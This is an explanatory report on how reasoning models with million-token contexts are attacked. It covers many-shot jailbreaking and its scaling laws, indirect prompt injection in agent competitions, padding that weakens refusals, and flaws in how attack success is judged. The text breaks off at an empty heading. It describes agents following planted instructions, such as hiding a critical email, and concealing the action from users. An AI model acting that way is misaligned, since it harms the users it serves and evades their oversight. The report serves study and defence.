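# Reasoning models and long context windows as an attack surface in multi-step deployments

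## Reasoning models, long contexts and how attacks are measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a chain of thought, intermediate text in which it works towards an answer, before it gives the answer. The leading models of late 2026 all do this and can take in roughly a million tokens at once. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools and reading the results. Reasoning and long contexts both affect security. A chain of thought lets a model compare a request with its rules before it acts, but it is also more text for an attacker to influence. Long contexts let agents finish large tasks, during which they read a great deal of text from strangers.

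### Tokens, context and reasoning effort

Language models handle text in tokens, pieces that range from a single character to a whole word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, files and web pages, and whatever the model has written so far.

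The big American developers offer context windows of about a million tokens. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, for the flagship that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same numbers for an earlier model in the series. LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released eight days earlier, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the same figure for the previous version. Google's Gemini 4 models have a limit of 1,048,576 tokens, and Google Cloud counts input, chain of thought, tool calls and final answer against it. Cheaper models now have windows of this size too. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, the small Claude Haiku 5.5 has a million tokens, while the larger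 but older Claude Opus 4.8 has 500,000. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises near-perfect retrieval, above 99%, over such lengths. That figure covers only finding a fact in a long text, which is a different skill from sticking to a rule throughout it.

A reasoning model uses part of this space for its own reasoning. The amount depends on the reasoning effort, a setting that has five levels on GPT-6 Astra, from low to max. TrustList notes that GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request to switch reasoning off. Outside researchers can therefore test how that model's security changes with the amount of reasoning, but they can't test the model with no reasoning at all.

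### Refusals and the agent loop

A model's initial training, on enormous amounts of text, does not teach it to refuse consistently, so developers train it to do so afterwards. They fine-tune the model on curated examples in which an assistant helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Then they have it write its own replies, score them, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), describes safety fine-tuning as a comparatively durable defence, because the resistance is then stored in the parameters and adds little overhead when the model is used.

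The tendency to refuse that a model acquires this way has exceptions. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token from everything in its context, so whether it refuses depends on all of that text, not only on the request. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this dependence by filling a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying.

An agent is a model running in a loop until a task is done. The model writes a call to a tool, such as one that searches a site, opens a file or runs tests. Ordinary software carries out the call and appends the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes its next call.

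A short count shows where the text comes from. Suppose a user asks an agent, in about 100 tokens, to find out why a program keeps crashing. The agent makes 50 tool calls, and each returns 3,000 tokens of code, logs or documentation:

50 × 3,000 = 150,000 tokens

In English prose, those 150,000 tokens would be 90,000 to 120,000 words. If the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning and tool calls at each of the fifty steps, that adds 25,000 tokens. The user has then written 100 of the 175,100 tokens, less than 0.1%, and the job has used less than a fifth of a million-token window. Text that entered the context at the third call is still there at the fiftieth, unless the surrounding software trims or summarises the context. Reasoning can persist too. According to Google Cloud, Gemini 3.5 Flash carries its reasoning forward from turn to turn by default.

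Developers label the source of each part of the context and train models to give the user's instructions more weight than text in a tool result. But the model receives the whole context as one sequence of tokens, so this ranking is a learned tendency.

### Two attackers

The user may be the attacker, trying to use a jailbreak to get help that the developer has trained the model to refuse. Xu and colleagues define this formally. The attacker starts with a harmful request *P* that the model *M* would normally refuse, applies a transformation *T*, such as a rewording or a fictional frame, and submits *T*(*P*). The attack succeeds if a judge, who sees the original request *P* and the reply *M*(*T*(*P*)), finds that the reply fulfils the request. The judge does not see *T*(*P*), since the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Like any customer, this attacker can usually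 only send text and read the replies, which is enough to notice a refusal, revise the prompt and try again.

In other attacks, the user is the victim. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in a web page, file or message that an agent will read while doing a task for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 41 such scenarios. In one of them, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final reply. Concealment is worth testing because users usually read only the final reply. The log of tool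 calls tends to be too long to check by eye, and providers of the strongest models typically do not show the raw chain of thought.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is of limited use against the third party, whose instruction may be as ordinary as marking an email as read. The model has to work out who an instruction came from, which is a different problem from recognising a harmful one.

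The third party also faces obstacles that a jailbreaking user does not. He normally cannot see the conversation, does not know which tools the agent has, and gets no reply. The competition removed most of these obstacles: participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact tool call they had to bring about. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. The results are an upper bound only with respect to the attacker's knowledge, since more time or better attackers might have found more attacks that worked.

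### What "more vulnerable" can mean

Calling one model more vulnerable than another may mean that each attack is more likely to succeed, that attackers have more places to attack from, or that a successful attack does more harm. One of these can increase while another decreases.

Suppose a new model follows a planted instruction 1% of the time, where its predecessor did so 2% of the time. It is twice as robust per attempt. But its longer context lets it take on bigger jobs, so in a month it reads 40 pages containing planted instructions, where the old model read 10. The expected number of successful injections per month rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the owner has also allowed the new model to change code as well as read it, each success can do more harm. The harmful actions in the competition ranged from a missed deadline to a backdoor in a codebase, and an agent without write access cannot insert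 a backdoor even if it follows the injected instruction. The severity of a jailbreak also depends partly on capability, because a weak model's answer to a forbidden request may be useless, while a strong model's may be correct.

Most published figures measure the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds, with other conditions held fixed. Every scenario in the competition had one place for the planted text and a defined target action, which makes the models comparable. This design doesn't measure how many such places an agent encounters in a day of real use, but the scenarios suggest there are many. The planted text appeared in code comments, configuration files, product reviews, incoming messages, sidebars and advertisements.

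### Success rates and repeated attempts

The usual metric is the attack success rate, which can be calculated per attempt or per scenario. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios (or of harmful requests, in a jailbreak test) in which at least one attempt succeeds within a set number of tries.

The choice of denominator changes the success rate considerably. In the competition, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The rate for submissions is higher because participants could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which gives rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

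A success rate also applies only to the reasoning effort at which the model was tested. The organisers ran 10 of the 13 models with reasoning switched off, to be fair to those that cannot reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three exceptions. The gap between the highest and lowest success rates therefore reflects differences in settings as well as between models.

To get from the rate per attempt to the risk from a persistent attacker, people often use a simple formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is

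1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But *p* is usually an average over many scenarios, and very different models can have the same average. Attacks on one model might succeed 1% of the time in every scenario, while attacks on another succeed 10% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. Both models have an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt.

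| Attempts in each scenario | Scenarios broken, if every scenario has a 1% chance | Scenarios broken, if a tenth have a 10% chance and the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 10.0% |

An attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed in every scenario against the uniform model. Against the patchy one, further attempts don't help after the first few dozen, and a developer who finds the weak tenth of scenarios can concentrate on it. Putting the average *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* always overstates the share of scenarios broken when scenarios differ and *k* is more than one, because the expression flattens out as *p* grows.

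The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and it can give too low or too high a figure when they aren't. An attacker who learns from refusals does better on the fiftieth try than on the first, so the figure is too low. It is too high for a hundred near-copies of one bad prompt, because they tend to fail together.

Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. This does not establish the uniform case, because participants kept succeeding in scenarios that they or others had already broken. There were 8,648 successes across 533 pairings of model and scenario, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates. Plotting the share of scenarios broken against the number of attempts made in each would settle the question.

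Xu and colleagues also object that attack results can be unstable. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so a prompt that worked once may not work again, and an attack with a high success rate may fail to reproduce. An attack that succeeds at least once in 100 tries and one that succeeds every time both count as breaches, but the difference matters to an attacker who needs the agent to fail on a particular occasion.

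### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many tests run a fixed list of known attacks against a model. Such a test takes few resources, anyone can repeat it, and every model gets the same prompts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the target responds.

A fixed list of attacks becomes a less useful test over time, because developers can train against published attacks and prompts written to beat an older model may not work on a newer one. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and others, in which adaptive attacks got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A score of zero on a fixed list shows that the model withstands those attacks, but it is poor evidence of how the model would fare against a person who keeps trying.

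A weakness of adaptive tests is that the results depend on who attacks and for how long. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results, and participants could choose which scenarios to spend time on. Automated attacks, in which another language model writes and refines the prompts, are easier to standardise, but the results vary with the attacking model and the number of queries it may make. Adaptive attacks also become fixed once someone stores them. The organisers kept 2,679 successful attacks as a benchmark, and they intend to hold further competitions because they expect any such collection to become outdated.

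When the attacker can adapt also matters. Participants could rewrite their planted text between attempts, but they could not intervene once the agent had started its turn. In a multi-turn attack, where the user spreads a jailbreak over several messages, the attacker adapts during the attempt, and each attempt is a whole conversation. The success rate of such an attack is not directly comparable to a rate per single prompt.

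### Who decides that an attack worked

Deciding whether an attack on an agent succeeded can be fairly mechanical. In 39 of the 41 competition scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the target action. In most of these, a language model also scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the reply had to score above 7. The organisers based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Requiring concealment lowers the measured success rate because, where both checks applied, an attack counted as failed if the agent took the harmful action and then mentioned it to the user.

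Jailbreaks are harder to score because the judge must decide whether a reply gives real help with a harmful request. Early studies counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it was a rambling non-answer. Most researchers now use a language model as the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judges on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. The harder set contained 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that recurs in jailbreak research, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but its precision was 64.7%, so more than a third of the replies it marked as successes were failures. Mu's percentages imply that the judge marked 85 replies as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed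 18 real ones. It would therefore give an attack success rate of 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels. The gap is that small only because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

The best of the six, JADES, breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly passed 3.9% of the failed attacks in the harder set and 5.8% in the other. Those are good figures for comparing weak models. For a strong one they are still too high. If an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time, a judge that catches every real success and wrongly passes 5.8% of the failures will report

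1% + 5.8% × 99% ≈ 6.7%

and about 85% of the reported successes will be mistakes. This is a rough calculation, because plain refusals are easy to recognise and a robust model produces many of them. Still, for any given rate of false alarms, the better a model resists, the larger the share of its apparent failures that comes from the judge. Repeated attempts make it worse. A judge that errs on one failed reply in a thousand will, over 100 attempts per scenario, wrongly report nearly 10% of the unbroken scenarios as broken.

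Judges also use different criteria. JailbreakRadar's judge can accept an incomplete or fictionalised answer if it is relevant and adds something of substance, while StrongReject's rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The same half-useful answer may therefore count as a success in one paper and a failure in another.

Mu ran five of the six judges on the same substitute language model, which had no safety restrictions so that it would not refuse to read harmful text. The figures therefore compare the judging methods more than the finished products. One of the two test sets also came from the makers of JADES, though JADES came first on both. A larger limitation for this report is that the replies came from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, none of which is a reasoning model. A reasoning model may work out the harmful detail in its chain of thought and then decline to give it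 in its final answer. A judge that reads only the answer will count this as a refusal, even though the chain of thought contains the harmful detail.

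## Filling the context with examples of compliance

Many-shot jailbreaking was the first widely known attack that long context windows made possible. At the start of 2023, a context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million or more, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Researchers already knew that a handful of invented examples of compliance could weaken a model's refusals. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the research paper by Anil, Durmus and colleagues behind the announcement, raised the number to hundreds. Before publishing, Anthropic warned other developers and added defences to its own systems, so the success rates in the paper are historical.

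### The attack on the models of 2023

The attacker writes an imaginary conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, adds the question they want answered, and sends everything as a single prompt. Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write the examples, so producing hundreds of them took little work. Their main target was Anthropic's Claude 2.0, and the table shows the share of harmful questions it answered.

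| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. The judge was another copy of Claude 2.0, which matched 98% of 2,000 hand-applied labels. Judging errors could explain the small figures in the first row, but not the large ones further down.

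Anil and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. With around 128 examples, all four models gave the undesirable answer almost every time. However, the questions in this comparison were yes-or-no items from a test for psychopathic traits, and getting a model to answer "yes" to one is much easier than getting usable instructions for a crime. The result shows that the models shared the weakness, but not how dangerous it was in each.

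An attacker who wants forbidden knowledge usually has no examples of it to put in the prompt. For questions about deception, examples only about discrimination did not work, but a mixture of every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. In most other categories, mismatched examples weakened the attack, though adding more of them still made it more effective. A varied enough set of examples might therefore work as a general-purpose jailbreak.

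### Why examples compete with safety training

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Given a list of English words with their French translations, for instance, it will translate the next English word. Researchers call this in-context learning. In a many-shot prompt, the examples show the assistant answering every question, which makes the model more likely to answer the next one and counteracts the safety training that makes it more likely to refuse. In the harmful-question tests, models still refused after five examples but often answered after hundreds.

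Anil and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. On harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, performance improved with more examples, following the same type of curve as the attack. The attack also worked when the researchers replaced the speaker labels "user" and "assistant" with unrelated words. They measured the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Over the first few examples, the activations for the new labels came to resemble those for the real ones, as the model learned from context which word stood for the assistant.

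Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked the activations for the harmful question in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. After one example, these activations lay among those of other harmful prompts. As the number of examples rose to 16, they moved steadily until they lay among those of harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which each example shifts the model's computation roughly as a training step on that example would. Their derivation is an approximation that holds only for small shifts, and they observed the drift in a two-dimensional projection of a much larger space. The measurements are consistent with the fine-tuning account, but they don't establish that the drift causes the model to comply.

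### The power law

The success rate is a blunt measure when an attack almost never works, because zero successes in 200 attempts could mean a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a given harmful reply. They found that it followed a power law:

E[−log P(harmful reply | *n* examples)] = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

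*P* is the probability of the harmful reply, *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, and E is the average over many questions. The negative logarithm turns a small probability into a large number, so a lower value on the left means a more effective attack. *C* sets the starting level, which depends on how unlikely the reply is with very few examples. The exponent *α* is how fast the model learns from the examples. *K* is the level that the curve approaches as *n* grows without limit. If *K* is zero, enough examples will bring the probability as close to 1 as the attacker likes, but if *K* is positive, the probability levels off below 1.

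With made-up constants *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0, and natural logarithms, 16 examples give

8 × 16^(−0.5) = 8 / 4 = 2

and a typical probability of e^(−2), or 13.5%. Four times as many examples halve the value to 1, which corresponds to 36.8%. The table below adds two imaginary defences, one that doubles *C* and one that halves *α*.

| Examples | No defence (*C* = 8, *α* = 0.5) | *C* doubled to 16 | *α* halved to 0.25 |
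|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 24.3% |

Doubling *C* makes the model look extremely safe in a test with one example, but an attacker can cancel the effect by using four times as many examples. Halving *α* doesn't change the result of the one-example test, but it raises the number of examples needed to reach 36.8% from 64 to 4,096. A developer who tests only short prompts would therefore prefer doubling *C*, even though halving *α* protects better against long prompts.

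The formula tracks the probability of one particular wording of an answer, so the probabilities in this example are not success rates. The two are close for a yes-or-no question, but a long harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

### Larger models learned the pattern from fewer examples

Anil and colleagues fitted the law to Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful reply, and their exponents were higher. Anthropic attributes this to larger models generally being better at in-context learning. The same ability that lets a model pick up a user's house style from samples also lets it pick up compliance from a forged transcript.

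The size effect does not hold for every task. In an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues found that performance on a truthfulness test and a set of school mathematics problems followed a different law. In that law, model size changes the level of the curve but not its exponent. The law did not fit the psychopathy items.

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% of those to Qwen2.5 7B, but on only about 10% of those to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are far more capable. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, since the Claude comparison varied size within one family, while these four models also differ in their safety training. So a more capable model need not be easier to attack in this way once its developer has worked on the problem.

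### What fine-tuning changed

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed during ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The starting level *C* rose, which made a harmful reply less likely when the prompt contained no examples. The exponent *α* did not fall, and *K* did not change noticeably.

They then trained on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples of harmful compliance followed by a harmless reply, and tested on prompts with up to 30 examples. Again *C* rose and *α* stayed about the same, and reinforcement learning on such prompts gave the same result. The jailbreak still worked after training but needed a longer prompt. Anil and colleagues accept that this may be enough if the context window is short, but they also found that adding a second known jailbreak to every example made the attack more effective at every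 length tested, which lets an attacker avoid some of the extra length.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation for this pattern. Suppose the model weighs two hypotheses about the conversation, that the assistant in it refuses harmful requests or that it complies. Each example of compliance is *r* times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. By Bayes' theorem, after *n* examples

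odds of a compliant assistant = prior odds × *r*^*n*

If safety training lowers only the prior odds of compliance, enough examples can still overcome it. If each example multiplies the odds by *r* = 1.2, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 become even after 38 examples. Training that lowers the prior odds by another factor of 1,000 raises the number of examples only to 76.

Arora and colleagues fitted a fuller version of this law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The tuning lowered the prior for harmful behaviour but did not stop the model from learning that behaviour from examples. Other curves, including the power law, fitted the data about as well, so the researchers do not claim that language models are Bayesian. The choice of law still matters to a defender, because raising *C* under the power law multiplies the number of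 examples an attacker needs, while lowering the prior under the Bayesian law only adds to that number.

A later experiment did flatten the curve. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 prompts, a mix of normal conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper reply. They combined this with input sanitisation, where the host removes the special markers that separate speakers, so an attacker has to improvise labels. Half of the training attacks used improvised labels.

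With 48 examples in the prompt and no defence, the original model replied appropriately to about 55% of the harmful questions in one test set. After fine-tuning, it did so for 98%. In another test, where the examples showed an assistant insulting its users, appropriate replies rose from under 5% to at least 97%. Sanitisation alone stopped the jailbreaks in three of the four test sets, but it did not stop the insults. The curve became substantially less steep, and in several cases it became flat.

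Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the improvised labels in their training data, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise. The cause remains uncertain because they also used a different model and longer training prompts, with 8 to 65 examples compared with at most ten. For one set of harmful questions, where some slope remained, they projected that jailbreaks would return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times their 8,192-token window but about 3% of a million-token one. They suggest that training on longer attacks might raise this limit, but they did not test it.

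The experiment also bears on whether a developer can suppress this kind of learning without losing the useful kind. Anil and colleagues feared that the two might rely on the same mechanisms. The fine-tuned model still learned an artificial number task from examples as well as before, though one task is weak evidence that in-context learning in general survived. It also refused fewer harmless requests. But when language-model judges compared replies in long, ordinary conversations, they preferred those of the original model. Attempts to block the attack by altering activations either had no effect or disrupted normal learning too.

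Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its mitigation neutralised the attack even with 256 examples. Yet the model that Ackerman and Panickssery started from belongs to the Llama 3 family, and 48 examples were enough to get inappropriate replies to nearly half of one set of harmful questions. The tests used different questions and judges, so they don't refute Meta's measurement, but they show that the result did not carry over to every form of the attack.

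### Adding text around the prompt

A developer can also add to the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues compared two such defences against prompts with 205 examples. Putting 20 harmful questions with refusals before the attack lowered its success rate from 61% to 54%. Putting a written warning both before and after the attack lowered the rate to 2%. They place this test in the deception category, but in their appendix they describe 256 questions from all categories. The appendix description fits the results better, because 61% is close to the four-category average of 59% and well below the 73% for deception. They left the effect of the warning on harmless requests to future work.

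The two defences differed in content as well as position. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of position by moving the same example, a harmful question with a refusal, to different places in a many-shot prompt. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58.0% with the example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the attacker's final question. Position therefore accounts for most of the effect, and probably for much of the gap between the two earlier defences, since only the warning also appeared at the end.

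Chen and colleagues explain the result as a corrective step that pulls the harmful question's activations back to where they were. This can't be literally right for the models they examined. Those models process text from left to right, so nothing added after a question can change the activations at the question. The added refusal can only influence later computation, including the reply. The defence may work for a simpler reason, for instance because the most recent example has the most influence.

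The added refusal also worked on the other models, reducing the attack success rate from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with little loss on ordinary benchmarks. Chen and colleagues present these figures as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere they report 22.0% for undefended Qwen at 32 examples and 39.5% only at 256. All the attacks came from earlier papers, so an attacker who knows about the added refusal might do better.

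### Reasoning models, and the missing tests of 2026

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried the many-shot attack on OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, which had not been trained specifically against it. In one experiment, the user's task was a mathematics problem, and the attacker controlled a marked part of the prompt that the model was told to ignore. The attacker filled it with examples of wrong answers, such as 42 for every problem. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length the success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned more.

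In one exception, where the examples showed the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest amounts of reasoning, became more successful as reasoning increased, and only later declined. Zaremba and colleagues believe that with so little reasoning the model could not carry out the attacker's pattern. It needed some reasoning to follow the pattern and more to notice the instruction to ignore the examples.

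The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on harmful requests. When the researchers put the requests in the past tense, asking how people used to do something, the rate reached 25%, and more reasoning did not appear to help. They attribute this to ambiguity, since a historical question may have an acceptable answer. Some of that 25% may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful rather than the effect of the examples.

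Searches of the research literature found many-shot tests on models released as late as 2025 but none on models released in 2026, although developers' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, may contain some. In tests by Chen and colleagues, undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, gave harmful replies in 10.7% of cases with 256 examples, and DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, in 12.1%.

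The rates for Claude 2.0 are no substitute for measurements of current models, because developers have since changed their training and added other safeguards, and the space available to an attacker has grown. A million-token window would hold some 2,900 examples of the length Anil and colleagues used (about 340 tokens each), more than eleven times the most they tried. Predicting what such a prompt would do to a current model requires that model's own values of *C*, *α* and *K*.

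## What sheer length does to refusals

The examples in a many-shot jailbreak show an assistant complying, but they also make the prompt very long. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of length by filling prompts with essays, placeholder Latin or random tokens instead. This filler can make some models refuse more often and others less often. Some of the change occurs because models lose track of the task entirely.

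### Filler in place of harmful examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, placed 50 harmful questions at the end of prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and gave them to open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They had first removed any question that a model would answer when asked directly. The filler before each question was harmful examples, harmless examples, essays or lorem ipsum (mock Latin placeholder text). GPT-4o judged the replies with about 96% accuracy. The table shows the share of questions that drew a harmful answer when the filler was lorem ipsum.

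| Model | Shortest prompt | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% | 48% | 45% | 29% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 24% | 42% | 12% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 30% | 26% | 2% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36% | 85% | 32% | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 4% | 6% | 14% | 18% |

Llama 3.1 70B refused nearly everything when the prompt was short and almost nothing at full length. No other model did this. Qwen2.5 72B, a model of about the same size, hardly changed, and three of the models were weakest at medium lengths. Each question is worth two percentage points, so differences of a few points mean little.

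Kim and colleagues conclude that context length matters more than the filler's content. They filled 128,000 tokens with 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. As the prompt went from half full to full, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 70B rose from 3% to 88% with the long examples, from 4% to 85% with the medium ones and from 31% to 80% with the short ones. For that model, length clearly mattered more than the number of examples. But length can't explain another of their results. A single harmless question and answer, about 250 tokens long, raised the success rate against the same model from 3% to 83%, while 512 harmless pairs raised it only to 33%.

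All the prompts with harmless or meaningless filler also opened with a jailbreak instruction telling the model that its restrictions no longer applied. Kim and colleagues tested a neutral instruction only with harmful examples as the filler. Their results therefore show that filler can make a jailbreak work better or worse, but not whether filler alone would get a model to comply with a plain harmful request. The sharpest jump also came at the very end of the models' 128,000-token context window, and a model with a million-token window might not behave the same way at that length.

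### Harmful tasks for padded agents

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents without the jailbreak instruction. It used the 44 harmful tasks in the public test set of AgentHarm, a benchmark that covers categories such as fraud and disinformation. Each task takes several calls to simulated tools, and AgentHarm also has harmless tasks for comparison. The study used the easiest version of the tasks, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call, so that failures would reflect the padding more than the difficulty of the task.

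They added up to 200,000 tokens of four kinds of padding:

- random tokens
- fiction unrelated to the task
- Wikipedia articles and textbook passages on related topics
- descriptions of other tasks, which the agent was told to ignore

The padding went either before or after the task description. A language model judged whether the agent refused, and a fixed rubric scored how much of the task the agent completed. The next table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

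| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Halved on harmless tasks, fell to a third on harmful ones |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high at every length | Low on harmful tasks throughout; harmless tasks tested only up to 10,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points on harmless tasks |
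| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero on harmless tasks |

The paper by Hadeliya and colleagues is inconsistent about how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. The abstract puts the rate at about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but the results section describes it as half the original rate, which would be about 40%. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate did not change steadily as padding increased. The model refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, though its performance continued to fall.

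GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks most often when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues did not test code, logs or web pages, which fill the contexts of real agents, so random tokens may exaggerate the disruption caused by an ordinary long session.

### Refusing less without doing more harm

An agent that has lost track of its task does not refuse, but it does not complete the harmful task either. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but it was no more useful to an attacker because it scored zero on harmless tasks and its score on harmful ones had also dropped steeply. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying, although the effect was small. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and completed slightly more of the harmful tasks.

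For GPT-4.1-nano, a rough calculation can separate refusal from competence. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. If lost competence were the only cause, the score on harmful tasks should also have halved, but it fell to a third. The extra factor is

(1/3) ÷ (1/2) ≈ 0.67

Over the same range, the share of harmful tasks that the model did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, a factor of 0.63. So the loss of competence and the rise in refusals together account for roughly the whole drop, with the loss of competence contributing somewhat more. The calculation assumes that padding impairs performance on harmful and harmless tasks equally and that refusals of harmless tasks did not also rise.

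A higher refusal rate need not mean that the model detected more harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. An agent given 200,000 random tokens might reply that it can't help because the request is unclear, and a judge could mark this as a refusal. Comparisons between models are also unreliable, because GPT-4.1-nano judged three of the four models, including itself. It missed many of GPT-5's refusals, which often came with a harmless alternative, so the researchers had GPT-4o judge GPT-5 with a stricter prompt.

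### Refusals that come too late

In a chat, a refusal normally means the user gets nothing harmful. But an agent can refuse after it has made several tool calls. If asked to fabricate a compromising picture and post it, an agent might generate the picture and then decline to post it, so the picture still exists. In a real deployment, the early steps could also include copying private data or sending a message, which a later refusal does not undo.

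Hadeliya and colleagues found that late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with longer contexts, especially in Grok 4 Fast. The refusal rate doesn't reflect this, because a refusal at the fifth step counts the same as one at the start. But the rubric gives credit for completed steps, so a task can be recorded as both refused and partly done.

Stopping partway through a harmful task is still better than finishing it, and sometimes an agent can't recognize the harm earlier. A request to look up a person's address may seem innocent until the next instruction reveals its purpose. But the AgentHarm tasks in this experiment spelled out every step at the beginning, so the agents had the information they needed to refuse at once.

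### Possible causes

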